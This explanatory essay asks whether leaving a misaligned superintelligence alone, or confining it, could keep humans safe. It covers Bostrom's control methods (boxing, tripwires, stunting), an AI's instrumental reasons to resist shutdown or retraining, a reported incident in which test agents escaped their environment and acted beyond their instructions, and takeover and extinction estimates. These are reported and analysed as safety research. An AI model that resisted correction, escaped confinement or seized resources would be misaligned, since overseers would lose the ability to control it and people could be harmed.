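# Whether leaving a superintelligence alone, or confining it, could keep humans safe

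## What leaving a superintelligence alone could mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, points out that many leading AI companies say they intend to build one within the coming decade. The central worry is that it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or humanity do not want. People who talk of leaving a superintelligence alone can mean two very different things. Some think humans could live safely beside even a misaligned one if they took care not to provoke it. Others would confine it and communicate with it as little as possible.

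The worry dates back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that humans would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reproduce the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

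Writers who quote Good often omit that condition, as Gizmodo has noted. They also tend to omit the opening sentence of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early. His condition is awkward because the machine itself must supply the instructions for controlling it, so it must be docile before anyone has them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reprinted by The Decoder, Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

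### Goals and the off switch

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be docile, or at least kind. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that this skill can serve any end. A very intelligent machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He calls this independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns what is possible, and he adds that building a machine with a particular goal might still be hard in practice. But it does imply that a superintelligence would not be good simply because it was intelligent.

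If an engineer switches off the machine that calculates pi, it produces no more digits. A machine able to plan ahead could work out that it will produce more digits if the power stays on, and more still if the engineer never reaches the switch. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike engineers to reach this conclusion. Survival is an instrumental goal for it, meaning something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any final goal. Retraining poses the same threat as shutdown, since a machine retrained to count sand will calculate no more pi. Bostrom warns against picturing an inner urge behind any of this. He observes that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want.

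The argument applies only to systems whose final goals reach some way into the future. A system that cared only about answering one question in the next minute would gain little from surviving the hour. "Almost any goal" is also a strong claim. Gallow tested it in *Instrumental Divergence* using decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to luck and, as Bostrom had expected, another towards keeping one's present desires. These biases are a reason to expect such choices from an agent whose goals nobody knows, but they don't establish what any particular agent would do.

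Some evidence also comes from real systems. In August 2026, researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI had escaped their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had put a lot of work into improving their internet infrastructure, reasoning that it might help the group in some general way. Their instructions had not mentioned this. These agents were well short of superintelligence, and a single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, but Bostrom had described the same pattern fourteen years earlier.

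This is why leaving an AI alone appeals to people. If an AI has reason to fight humans because they might switch it off or retrain it, humans can remove that reason by giving up both. But other reasons can remain. Some goals are insatiable, meaning that more resources can always serve them a little better. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can always calculate more with more computers and electricity. An AI with such a goal may want what humans have even when it has nothing to fear from them.

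### What an AI can do and what it wants

Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it. Most later writers have looked for methods that humans could set up themselves, which Bostrom classified in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He starts from a familiar problem in economics. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent will not have to live in the house. Engineers who build a superintelligence would face the same problem with a far more capable agent, as the legal philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary of the book for IEET, a technology think tank.

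Bostrom describes two broad ways of dealing with a superintelligence: capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. A lead keeps a dog from reaching the postman, while training may remove the dog's wish to bite him, which matters most if the lead breaks. Bostrom argues that either kind of method has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful for anyone to impose one.

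He describes four kinds of capability control. Boxing, also known as confinement or containment, keeps the AI in an isolated environment with restricted channels to the world. In the most minimal version, the AI receives typed questions and can answer only yes or no. Writers call a confined AI that only answers questions an oracle, and they call a person who talks to a confined AI and can release it a gatekeeper. Boxing makes an AI less useful because it has fewer channels to the world.

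Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is the best way for it to get what it wants. Danaher finds the category confusing, with some justification, because one of Bostrom's examples begins by choosing the AI's goal. There, the AI values only certain secret strings of numbers, called tokens, which humans store and can destroy. The first token gives it 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1%, while defecting raises it to at least 2%. If losing a token also ends the supply, the AI does better by cooperating. A cooperating AI can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of its maximum value from the first token alone, while a defecting AI can expect at most 0.98 from all the tokens together.

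The scheme's weak point is that the people who hold the tokens might fall ill, make mistakes or lose power to someone else. An AI could take precautions against this that endanger them. Bostrom therefore does not think the scheme would necessarily work.

Stunting limits the AI with slow hardware, little memory or narrow data. The handicap has to be strong enough that the AI can't overcome it, but not so strong that it leaves only an ordinary dumb program. Even with narrow data, a very capable reasoner could infer a great deal about the world from facts about, say, the chemistry of peptides. Tripwires are tests and detectors, preferably ones the AI does not know about, that trigger a shutdown when it tries to breach its box, gains an unexpected ability or shows a suspicious change in its internal workings. Developers whose project keeps halting may grow impatient and start to make the tripwires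 less strict.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, quotes a review of the book by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simple ways of switching an AI off, even shutting down the power station. The usual answer to Clegg is the example of the pi machine, since a system that can foresee being switched off has a reason to prevent it. The guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to gain time, and that while one careful group restrains its AI, a less careful group may build another without restraints. It says this may be too gloomy, because a restrained AI could still do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation.

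### Free, confined or never built

Under a policy of non-interference, humans do not shut an AI down, retrain it, confine it or compete with it. The AI is free to act in the world, and humans hope it will have no reason for conflict with them. This policy uses none of Bostrom's four methods. Nothing humans do restrains the AI, so their safety depends entirely on what it chooses. In Good's terms, they have given up keeping the machine under control and are relying on something like its docility.

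Leaving a superintelligence alone might well be safe if its makers had managed to give it goals that included human welfare, but the safety would then come from motivation selection, the shaping of the AI's goals. Non-interference matters as a separate proposal only when the AI is misaligned or nobody can tell whether it is. Defenders of the proposal therefore have to show that even an AI with no concern for people would let them live.

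People probably confuse confinement with leaving an AI alone because both involve little contact. Under confinement, though, humans rather than the AI hold the power. They keep the AI in an isolated environment, decide what reaches it and can switch it off. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes the hope that even an AI with hostile goals would do no harm as long as the confinement holds. It then names two challenges, which are stopping the AI from acting on the world and from persuading someone to let it out. If the AI has any long-term goals, confinement interferes with them about as thoroughly as humans could. Humans cannot confine an AI and leave it alone at the same time, and switching from one policy to the other is also risky, because an AI that escaped would have direct evidence of how humans treat it when they have power over it.

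Leaving a superintelligence alone could also mean not building one. The Future of Life Institute's petition, with more than 71,000 signatures, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. OpenAI is trying to build more capable systems, but in its post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They would rather never build it than surrender human control, and they want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies respect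 it.

Altman and Brockman also doubt that good goals would be enough. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A supporter of non-interference could agree but draw the opposite conclusion, that humans could never have controlled such an AI and should plan to live without control.

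### What would count as a guarantee

People who ask whether either policy could guarantee safety seldom say how certain they need to be. The strictest standard is mathematical proof, and some computer scientists have argued from computability theory that no general method could prove that containment will work. Hardly anything people rely on meets that standard. The petition's standard, broad scientific consensus, is looser. A reasonable meaning of "guarantee" here is enough confidence to stake humanity on, which may fall short of proof.

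That is still a demanding standard, partly because the arrangement has to last. If a policy has a 1% chance of failing each year, independent of other years, its chance of lasting a century is about 37%. Reducing the risk over the century to roughly 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in ten thousand. If failure means extinction, nobody can learn from the first failure, so a run of years without one is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aircraft or a drug.

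People disagree about whether a superintelligence left alone would want anything that humans need, and whether it could believe a promise to leave it alone. The second question is a commitment problem, in which two parties would gain from a deal but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. It is also unclear whether the AI would have any reason to spare humans once it can run its own power stations and factories, because they may then have no leverage, meaning nothing to withhold from it and no way to punish it. The doubts about confinement are more practical. They concern whether gatekeepers would keep refusing to let the AI out, whether the hardware and software confining it would hold against something cleverer than their designers, and whether anyone could know that before switching it on.

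## The case that a superintelligence left alone would leave humans alone

The people who have given reasons to expect peace with a misaligned superintelligence don't share a school of thought. One founded a software company and another teaches law. The two who have put numbers on the question, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, think an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, and they don't recommend risking one. Together, the group's arguments still make a case that a superintelligence left alone would leave humans alone. Only the last one covered here, the argument from slight care, requires the AI to feel anything for humans.

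### Plenty of room elsewhere

In a Q&A transcript from the podcast Bankless, a host asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, why an AI could not simply leave Earth for somewhere more interesting and let people be. The question is natural because the solar system is very large and people use very little of it, with Earth intercepting less than a billionth of the sun's light.

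Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian entrepreneur whose company tests programmers' skills, developed the idea in a 2015 essay called *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*. He thinks species fight mainly because they compete for the same resources, or because they act against their own long-term interests, as humans do when they pollute the planet. He expects a superintelligence to be more rational and to need different things. Polar cold helps cool computers, a vacuum is useful for making electronics, and sunlight in space is strong and constant. A machine that does not die could also easily spend a few hundred years travelling to another star. So the AI might settle the deserts, the ocean floor or deep space, which people use little.

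*Would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (World of Weird Things, 2015) illustrates Svedic's idea with people building a rocket launch pad. They may destroy a beehive or two, but they have nothing against bees and remove no more hives than they must. The post disputes the conclusion because a new superintelligence would start out on Earth, where humans control the space and energy it would first need and might not want to hand them over.

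Svedic's argument is strongest if the AI's goals can be completed. An AI that wanted one enormous telescope on the far side of the Moon could build it and stop. If its goal can never be completed, the size of the solar system is much less reassuring, because the AI could use Earth as well as space. Yudkowsky argues that it would have no reason to let even Earth's small share of sunlight go to waste.

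### Not attacking first

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators panic and try to switch it off. In *The Second Renaissance*, an animated prequel to *The Matrix*, robots set up their own country and prosper through trade until humans blockade and then bomb it. Some people conclude from such stories that humans should avoid a war with machines by not starting one.

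Films are weak evidence that a superintelligence left alone would leave humans alone, because a plot about a war needs something to start it. Films also disagree on the point. World of Weird Things discusses *Age of Ultron*, in which an AI with the mission of saving the world decides to wipe out humanity because humans are violent. But the case for leaving a superintelligence alone doesn't depend on fiction, since an AI that expects nobody to switch it off has one less reason to attack. Even Yudkowsky granted part of this when a journalist sent him Svedic's essay. He expected that humans would try to threaten or destroy a superintelligence, perhaps with another AI, and that this would give it a motive to kill them.

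Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a more practical version of the argument. He expects misaligned AIs to appear well before any AI could overpower humanity. People could modify or delete these early AIs at any time, so the AIs would have good reason to hide their goals, escape or act pre-emptively, even if their goals were harmless. Barnett proposes giving them some of adults' legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they can pursue their goals openly. His proposal is milder than non-interference because he would keep some controls on AIs and would not give them a right to steal or kill.

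At the other extreme, The Island Problem's *Stay Out of Their Way* criticises a policy in which humans give the AIs whatever they want and hide in caves. It lists some reasons in favour, including that the AIs would have no cause to see humans as obstacles, and that the plan needs no complex coordination or new technology. The claim about coordination is doubtful. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a real threat to the first. To be harmless, humans would have to stop building rivals, which would take a great deal of coordination among everybody on Earth with enough computers.

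An AI doesn't have to care about humans for this argument to work, but self-defence has to be its only reason for harming them.

### Settling instead of fighting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, told Barnett that agents with different preferences will always look for ways to cheat one another. Barnett replied that humans also have different preferences and mostly live in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational parties to failed bargaining rather than to different values alone. Fighting destroys things both sides could have used, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer.

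Another participant in the discussion added examples. After Europe's wars of religion, people who still disagreed about God found they could live under a state that guaranteed religious liberty. Drug cartels, by contrast, may turn to violence partly because no court will protect their property. A rogue AI that humans would delete on discovery is in much the same position as a cartel.

Barnett applies the argument to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it has roughly human abilities. If it steals, humans may catch it and switch it off, and then it makes no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can buy wire and make paperclips openly. It probably ends up with more paperclips that way, so it has a reason to trade with people even though it has no interest in them.

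The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* that powerful parties often don't need a settlement, because they can avoid each other. Humans could probably come close to wiping out jellyfish, for example, but it's easier to swim somewhere else. Criminal gangs constantly harm one another but seldom fight until one is gone. Exterminating an enemy tends to take more effort as it goes on, since the survivors adapt and fight back. Brennan-Marquez concedes that a more capable AI could destroy humans more easily, but it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily, so he doesn't think greater capability by itself makes the worst outcome more likely.

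These arguments apply only if the AI would lose something it values by fighting and its goals are compatible with people being around. Barnett accepts that his argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, though he thinks such goals are rare. The bigger problem is that he assumes the AI has roughly human abilities. The paperclip maximiser obeys the law because humans might catch it, but a superintelligence may have little fear of being caught.

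Byrnes also objected that a settlement with a ruthless party can amount to extortion, in which humans pay the AI not to release a pandemic. Barnett agreed that this could happen, but he thinks humans would still be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy. He would personally count a comfortable retirement as a good outcome. He also said he had not fully defended this view.

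### What bees and ants have to do with it

A settlement is easier to keep if each side has something the other wants. Brennan-Marquez imagines worried bees in 10,000 BC who foresee that humans will reshape the planet and urge the hive to devote itself to surviving this. Their fear is reasonable, but if they understood pollination, they would see that humans would struggle to replace them. Humans now have a selfish reason to keep bees alive and even to protect them.

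Animals that could easily hurt each other sometimes leave each other alone. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could eat. Zoologists think the wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to catch among the monkeys. The monkeys may gain protection from other predators.

It is harder to say what humans would do for a superintelligence. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI wanting a rare species of orchid could build an army of orchid-hunting robots, but might find it easier to send people, who already have eyes, hands and legs. It might also want human teachers if it wished to learn about emotion or taste, or keep people in case they proved useful later. He admits that some of these arrangements would resemble farming, but replies that domestication has not obviously been a catastrophe for Bengal cats.

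People use ants to argue both sides. Humans rarely set out to harm ants, because they have better things to do, so a superintelligence might pay humans just as little attention. But humans also don't trade with ants, which suggests that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) explains the reasoning behind this second comparison, which is that ants have nothing humans need, and if they did, humans could take it. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful work in places too narrow or dangerous for people, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price with them. A superintelligence would be able to communicate with humans.

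The hopeful comparison with ants depends on the AI having no plans for the land humans live on. Builders who are indifferent to ants still pour concrete over their nests. Brennan-Marquez recognises this, and contrasts an AI that wants to make the Earth a perfect sphere, which would be fatal, with one that wants to master the game of Go exhaustively, which he thinks people might not notice. But Go is a worse example of a harmless goal than it looks, because it has about 10^170 legal positions, while the observable universe has perhaps 10^80 atoms. An AI that meant to master the game exhaustively would always have a use for more computers.

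The argument from mutual benefit doesn't require the AI to care about humans, but the AI must want something that humans can supply using fewer resources than any substitute would. Soares thinks this would not last. Humans keep cows, he writes, partly because they can't yet turn the materials in a cow into anything they would rather have, and the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. A sufficiently capable AI could take apart a human trading partner and build a better one. Brennan-Marquez's appeal to nature also suffers from survivorship bias, because a survey of the species living alongside humans today leaves out those that died out.

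### When humans no longer matter

Barnett argues that becoming useless to the AI would not necessarily put humans in danger. Once AIs do most of the work and hold most of the power, they will find it easier to kill humans, who can't do much to retaliate. But they will also gain less by it, because humans will be less able to obstruct them. He compares this to hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with a modern person's goals because there are few of them and they don't run the major governments. If they did, people who hated their policies might have a reason to fight them.

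Barnett considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill when they clear a forest despite having no quarrel with them. He gives three reasons to think humans would fare better. Humans can talk, plan and make agreements, so a society of AIs could accommodate them more easily than it could accommodate deer. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming weaker agents because each could one day be weaker than a newer model, just as people support protections for the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Finally, humans might enhance their abilities or move their minds onto computers, and so keep some role in the economy.

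Keeping humans alive would also take few resources. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly a twenty-trillionth of the sun's output, although crops and a liveable climate need far more sunlight. Soares worries that people could build rival superintelligences, and watching people to prevent this would take more resources. A commenter on his post replied that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would not use much compared with feeding that human.

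None of this requires kindness, since even the norm about weaker agents rests on the AIs' self-interest. But Barnett's main point is about AIs that would attack humans for getting in the way, and it gives less reason to expect safety from an AI that wants the land humans live on. Hunter-gatherers are an awkward example here because farmers and states took most of their territory, and seldom out of fear.

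### Caring one part in a billion

Soares notes that horses did not disappear after people stopped needing them, because some people like horses. He concludes that humans would be safe only if the AI liked having them around, and that nobody knows how to make an AI do that. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's total resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Sparing them would mostly just delay the AI, since industrialising as fast as possible would probably wreck the climate, and going carefully enough to keep Earth habitable might slow it by about a month. A month makes very little difference to an AI that plans to spend billions of years spreading across the universe. Because the AI would lose so little, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference about whether humans live or die would determine whether it spared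 them.

He compares this with how humans spend their resources. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year, and people spend vastly more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In another exchange with Soares, he estimated that humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to helping weak creatures get what they want. Anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth has to believe it would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. AI developers also train their systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which might leave some trace of kindness.

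Soares replied that there are many ways to care a little about something like humans, and most of them would not keep actual humans alive. For example, an AI might prefer to build an improved imitation of humans. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as giving it good goals.

The word "slight" can also mislead. Suppose an AI could reach a billion galaxies and wanted each of them equally. If sparing humans meant giving up one of them, the AI would have to value humans more than an entire galaxy, which is a large amount (perhaps a hundred billion stars) even though it is a small share of everything the AI wants. The AI would not have to value humans as much if it had diminishing returns, so that another galaxy added very little after the first few hundred million.

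In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt agrees that sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains would take even less, perhaps a trillionth. So an AI that cared very slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on a computer.

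An AI that did not care about humans might still keep them alive because others did. Aliens it later met might reward it for doing so. Greenblatt also takes seriously acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Distant civilisations that valued human survival might bargain with the AI in this way, although he is not sure that it would agree.

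Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at around 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at around 20%. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. It might not be enough if the AI is impatient and a month's delay matters to it, or if several AIs are racing one another and none can risk slowing down. The AI might also never get round to such a minor priority, as people and organisations often don't. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, mainly because an AI that developers had managed to make care about humans in the right way probably would not have taken over.

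Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Much of this comes from industrial expansion, but an AI might also kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed or to stay in power afterwards, and a very slight preference for keeping them alive would not do much to prevent that. Christiano makes a similar point about weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make humans back down, or kill humans because they can't otherwise be sure that humans are harmless. Leaving an AI alone could help here, since an AI that meets no resistance has less reason to kill anyone. But it would do nothing to stop a race between AIs, which Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

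Greenblatt thinks human extinction is unlikely, but he puts little weight on the rest of the case for non-interference. He expects that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them.

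## The case that it would take what humans need anyway

Greenblatt's hopes for human survival depend on the AI having some motive to keep people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly have no such motive, or none of a useful kind. The thesis of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". In their view, the AI would want energy and materials, including some that people need to survive, even if it didn't hate anyone or expect an attack. A promise to stay out of its way would not make it want them any less.

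### One goal that is never finished

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start with a scuba diver's need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once there will stop thinking about oxygen and won't stockpile canisters. The need is satiable because, past a certain point, more oxygen is no use. A wish to improve the world is different, since there is nearly always something left to improve. Someone with both goals still has a use for more resources after getting enough air, so the two goals together are insatiable.

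The same holds for a much longer list of goals. Suppose an AI has a thousand, and one nuclear power station produces enough energy to satisfy 999 of them completely. The last goal is to calculate digits of pi. With a second power station the AI could calculate more digits, and with a third, more still. Even if it cares very little about pi compared with its other goals, it would use the extra stations to calculate digits, because they wouldn't help with anything else.

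Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a single goal with no natural end is enough to make an AI prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on it. The messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is open-ended in this way. They expect the goals to be messy because goals emerge from training instead of being written by engineers, and nobody can yet reliably direct how they emerge.

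A goal that sounds easy to finish may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make a particular car red. After painting the car, it still can't be perfectly certain that the car is red, so it has a use for another sensor, and then for something to check that sensor. Someone might also paint the car blue, so the AI has a use for defences. If its goal is for the car to stay red for ever, the defences must be able to stop aliens who might arrive in millions of years, and no amount of defence is obviously enough.

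But an AI that is already 99.9999% certain of success can improve its chances by at most one in a million. If seizing the world's power stations carried even a one in 100,000 risk that humans would blow up the car in the fighting, the AI would do better to leave them alone. The example works only for an AI that can take what it wants at almost no risk, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence.

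### The quiet AI in the woods

Humans might not be safe even with an AI designed to do its job adequately and then stop. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement, compares such an AI to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. Making the servant might be the laziest thing to do. A lazy superintelligence could likewise build a more energetic AI to do its work, or rewrite itself to be less lazy, because disliking effort gives it no reason to object to effort by something else.

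Developers could try to train this out by penalising an AI whenever it does more than a task needs. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would be a superficial fix that failed as the AI became more capable. They also describe their argument about adding up goals as a simplification of a deeper one. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a judgement based on past research on the problem, not a proof.

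Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this case with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn though it has no feelings about them. Someone could write a version that gave away a few pawns when a win was certain, but that version would not be simpler. But the evidence from games is mixed. Programs trained only to maximise their chance of winning sometimes take longer than necessary to finish once a win is certain, because they aren't rewarded for finishing quickly.

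Yudkowsky also makes a much less technical argument, about the companies that build AI. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone. This is close to the best outcome a supporter of non-interference could hope for, but OpenAI would call it a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. Yudkowsky writes that some people stop working after they make their first million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, don't. Similarly, an AI that left humans alone wouldn't prevent companies from building a more ambitious one.

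Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid easygoing AIs. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that harder jobs, such as developing medical cures, take more initiative, so developers will train for more of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how far this demand extends in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote in 2025 when he was about to join Anthropic. He accepts that customers will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but doubts there is much demand for AIs that want to optimise every galaxy until the end of time.

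The story of the woods shows that contented superintelligences would not protect people for long if developers kept building others, though it doesn't show that any particular one would be ambitious. This is a second reason, besides the threat that a rival would pose to the first AI, why a policy of leaving AIs alone would have to include not building any more of them.

### Harm without hatred

Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anybody wants them gone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because people also want other things. People want land and timber, and chimpanzees live in some of the forests that supply them. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't protect the chimpanzees, because people can use that land and the forests too. Svedic hoped that an AI would prefer deserts or deep space to the places where people live, but an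 AI that can use both doesn't have to choose between them.

Chimpanzees still exist partly because some people protect them, so a little concern from a more powerful species can help. But the comparison also shows that a species can lose its habitat to others who bear it no ill will, and that having some protectors among them may not prevent this.

An AI that wanted nothing humans own might still see a threat in what they could make. Suppose a single galaxy would satisfy it completely. Humans couldn't compete with it for a galaxy, but Soares has pointed out that they could build a second superintelligence that could. Even if they built it by accident or for a harmless purpose, it would still be a competitor. This gives the first AI a reason to take away people's advanced computers and chip factories, and to make sure they don't build more. It is a reason to kill them only if killing them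 is easier or more certain to work.

People could also die as a side effect of industry. Even an AI that wanted only the resources of a few solar systems would have to begin on Earth. The most direct way to reach the other solar systems would be to strip Earth for materials, which would leave it uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such an AI could achieve everything it wanted without killing anyone, but they argue that it would have no reason to make the effort if it didn't care about people.

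In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if an AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. These figures already allow for the AI probably having some motive to spare people. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that people would be unlikely to die this way without fighting back, unless the AI had disempowered them completely and almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If Levin is right, people might sincerely promise to leave an AI alone and still attack its factories once the factories began to make the air unbreathable.

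### Seventy-seven dollars

Earth needs very little of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is that distance. This is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or a little under half a billionth.

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth would mean giving up half a billionth of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault would never notice the money was gone, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, because he needs a reason to give away even that small a sum.

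Arnault does give to charity, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny it, but Arnault gives to causes that matter to him. If he instead handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts. A person could spend $77 on vastly more things than that, so any one of them would be very unlikely to get the money. Another objection is that people already have the sunlight, so they would not be asking for a gift. Most humans would find that request more sympathetic, but only because humans tend to respect what others already have, and whether a misaligned AI would do so is part of what is in dispute.

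Perhaps people could trade for the sunlight they need. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same amount. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

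But the calculation compares trading with not trading, and assumes the Sylvanians will be there in either case. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would do better still by taking Sylvania's land. The horses that cars replaced could still do useful work, but that work wasn't always worth as much as their hay. Similarly, the AI would gain by leaving people their sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same sunlight.

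Yudkowsky offers the comparison with Arnault only as an answer to people who say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth, even if nobody had managed to make it care about humans. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, not counting crops. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so even in a far smaller solar system, and having more room would not make an AI that didn't care about people any more likely to spare them.

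The arithmetic refutes the idea that size alone protects people. It doesn't settle whether an AI would care about them, though Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that it would not. The argument also assumes that the AI wants all the Sun's energy and can collect it without much danger to itself, and critics have questioned both assumptions.

### Wanting more and going to get it

A bank clerk can nearly always use more money, and so has an insatiable goal in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Most clerks still don't rob the bank, because they think stealing is wrong, don't want to go to prison, and may earn a decent salary. Carlsmith thinks an AI's choice between cooperating and seizing power would depend on similar things: how content it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it minds failing, and how much it wants the power. By adding up an AI's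 goals, we could work out what it would do with a spare power station it was given, but not what it would do to get one.

Carlsmith also questions whether an AI would have many different goals. It might end up caring only about some strange version of the reward it received in training. But his main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking over the world as having almost no downside for an AI, so that even the slightest ambition makes it worthwhile. An AI might instead refuse certain actions whatever it would gain from them. A person who refuses to lie doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and won't tell one now even to avoid telling five later. If an AI refused just as firmly to seize power, it wouldn't do so even to calculate more digits of pi.

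This objection is most convincing for AIs that humans could still stop. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help make their successors safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. A superintelligence left alone would have little fear of failing, because nobody would be trying to stop it, so its restraint would have to come almost entirely from whatever aversion to taking power its developers had managed to instil.

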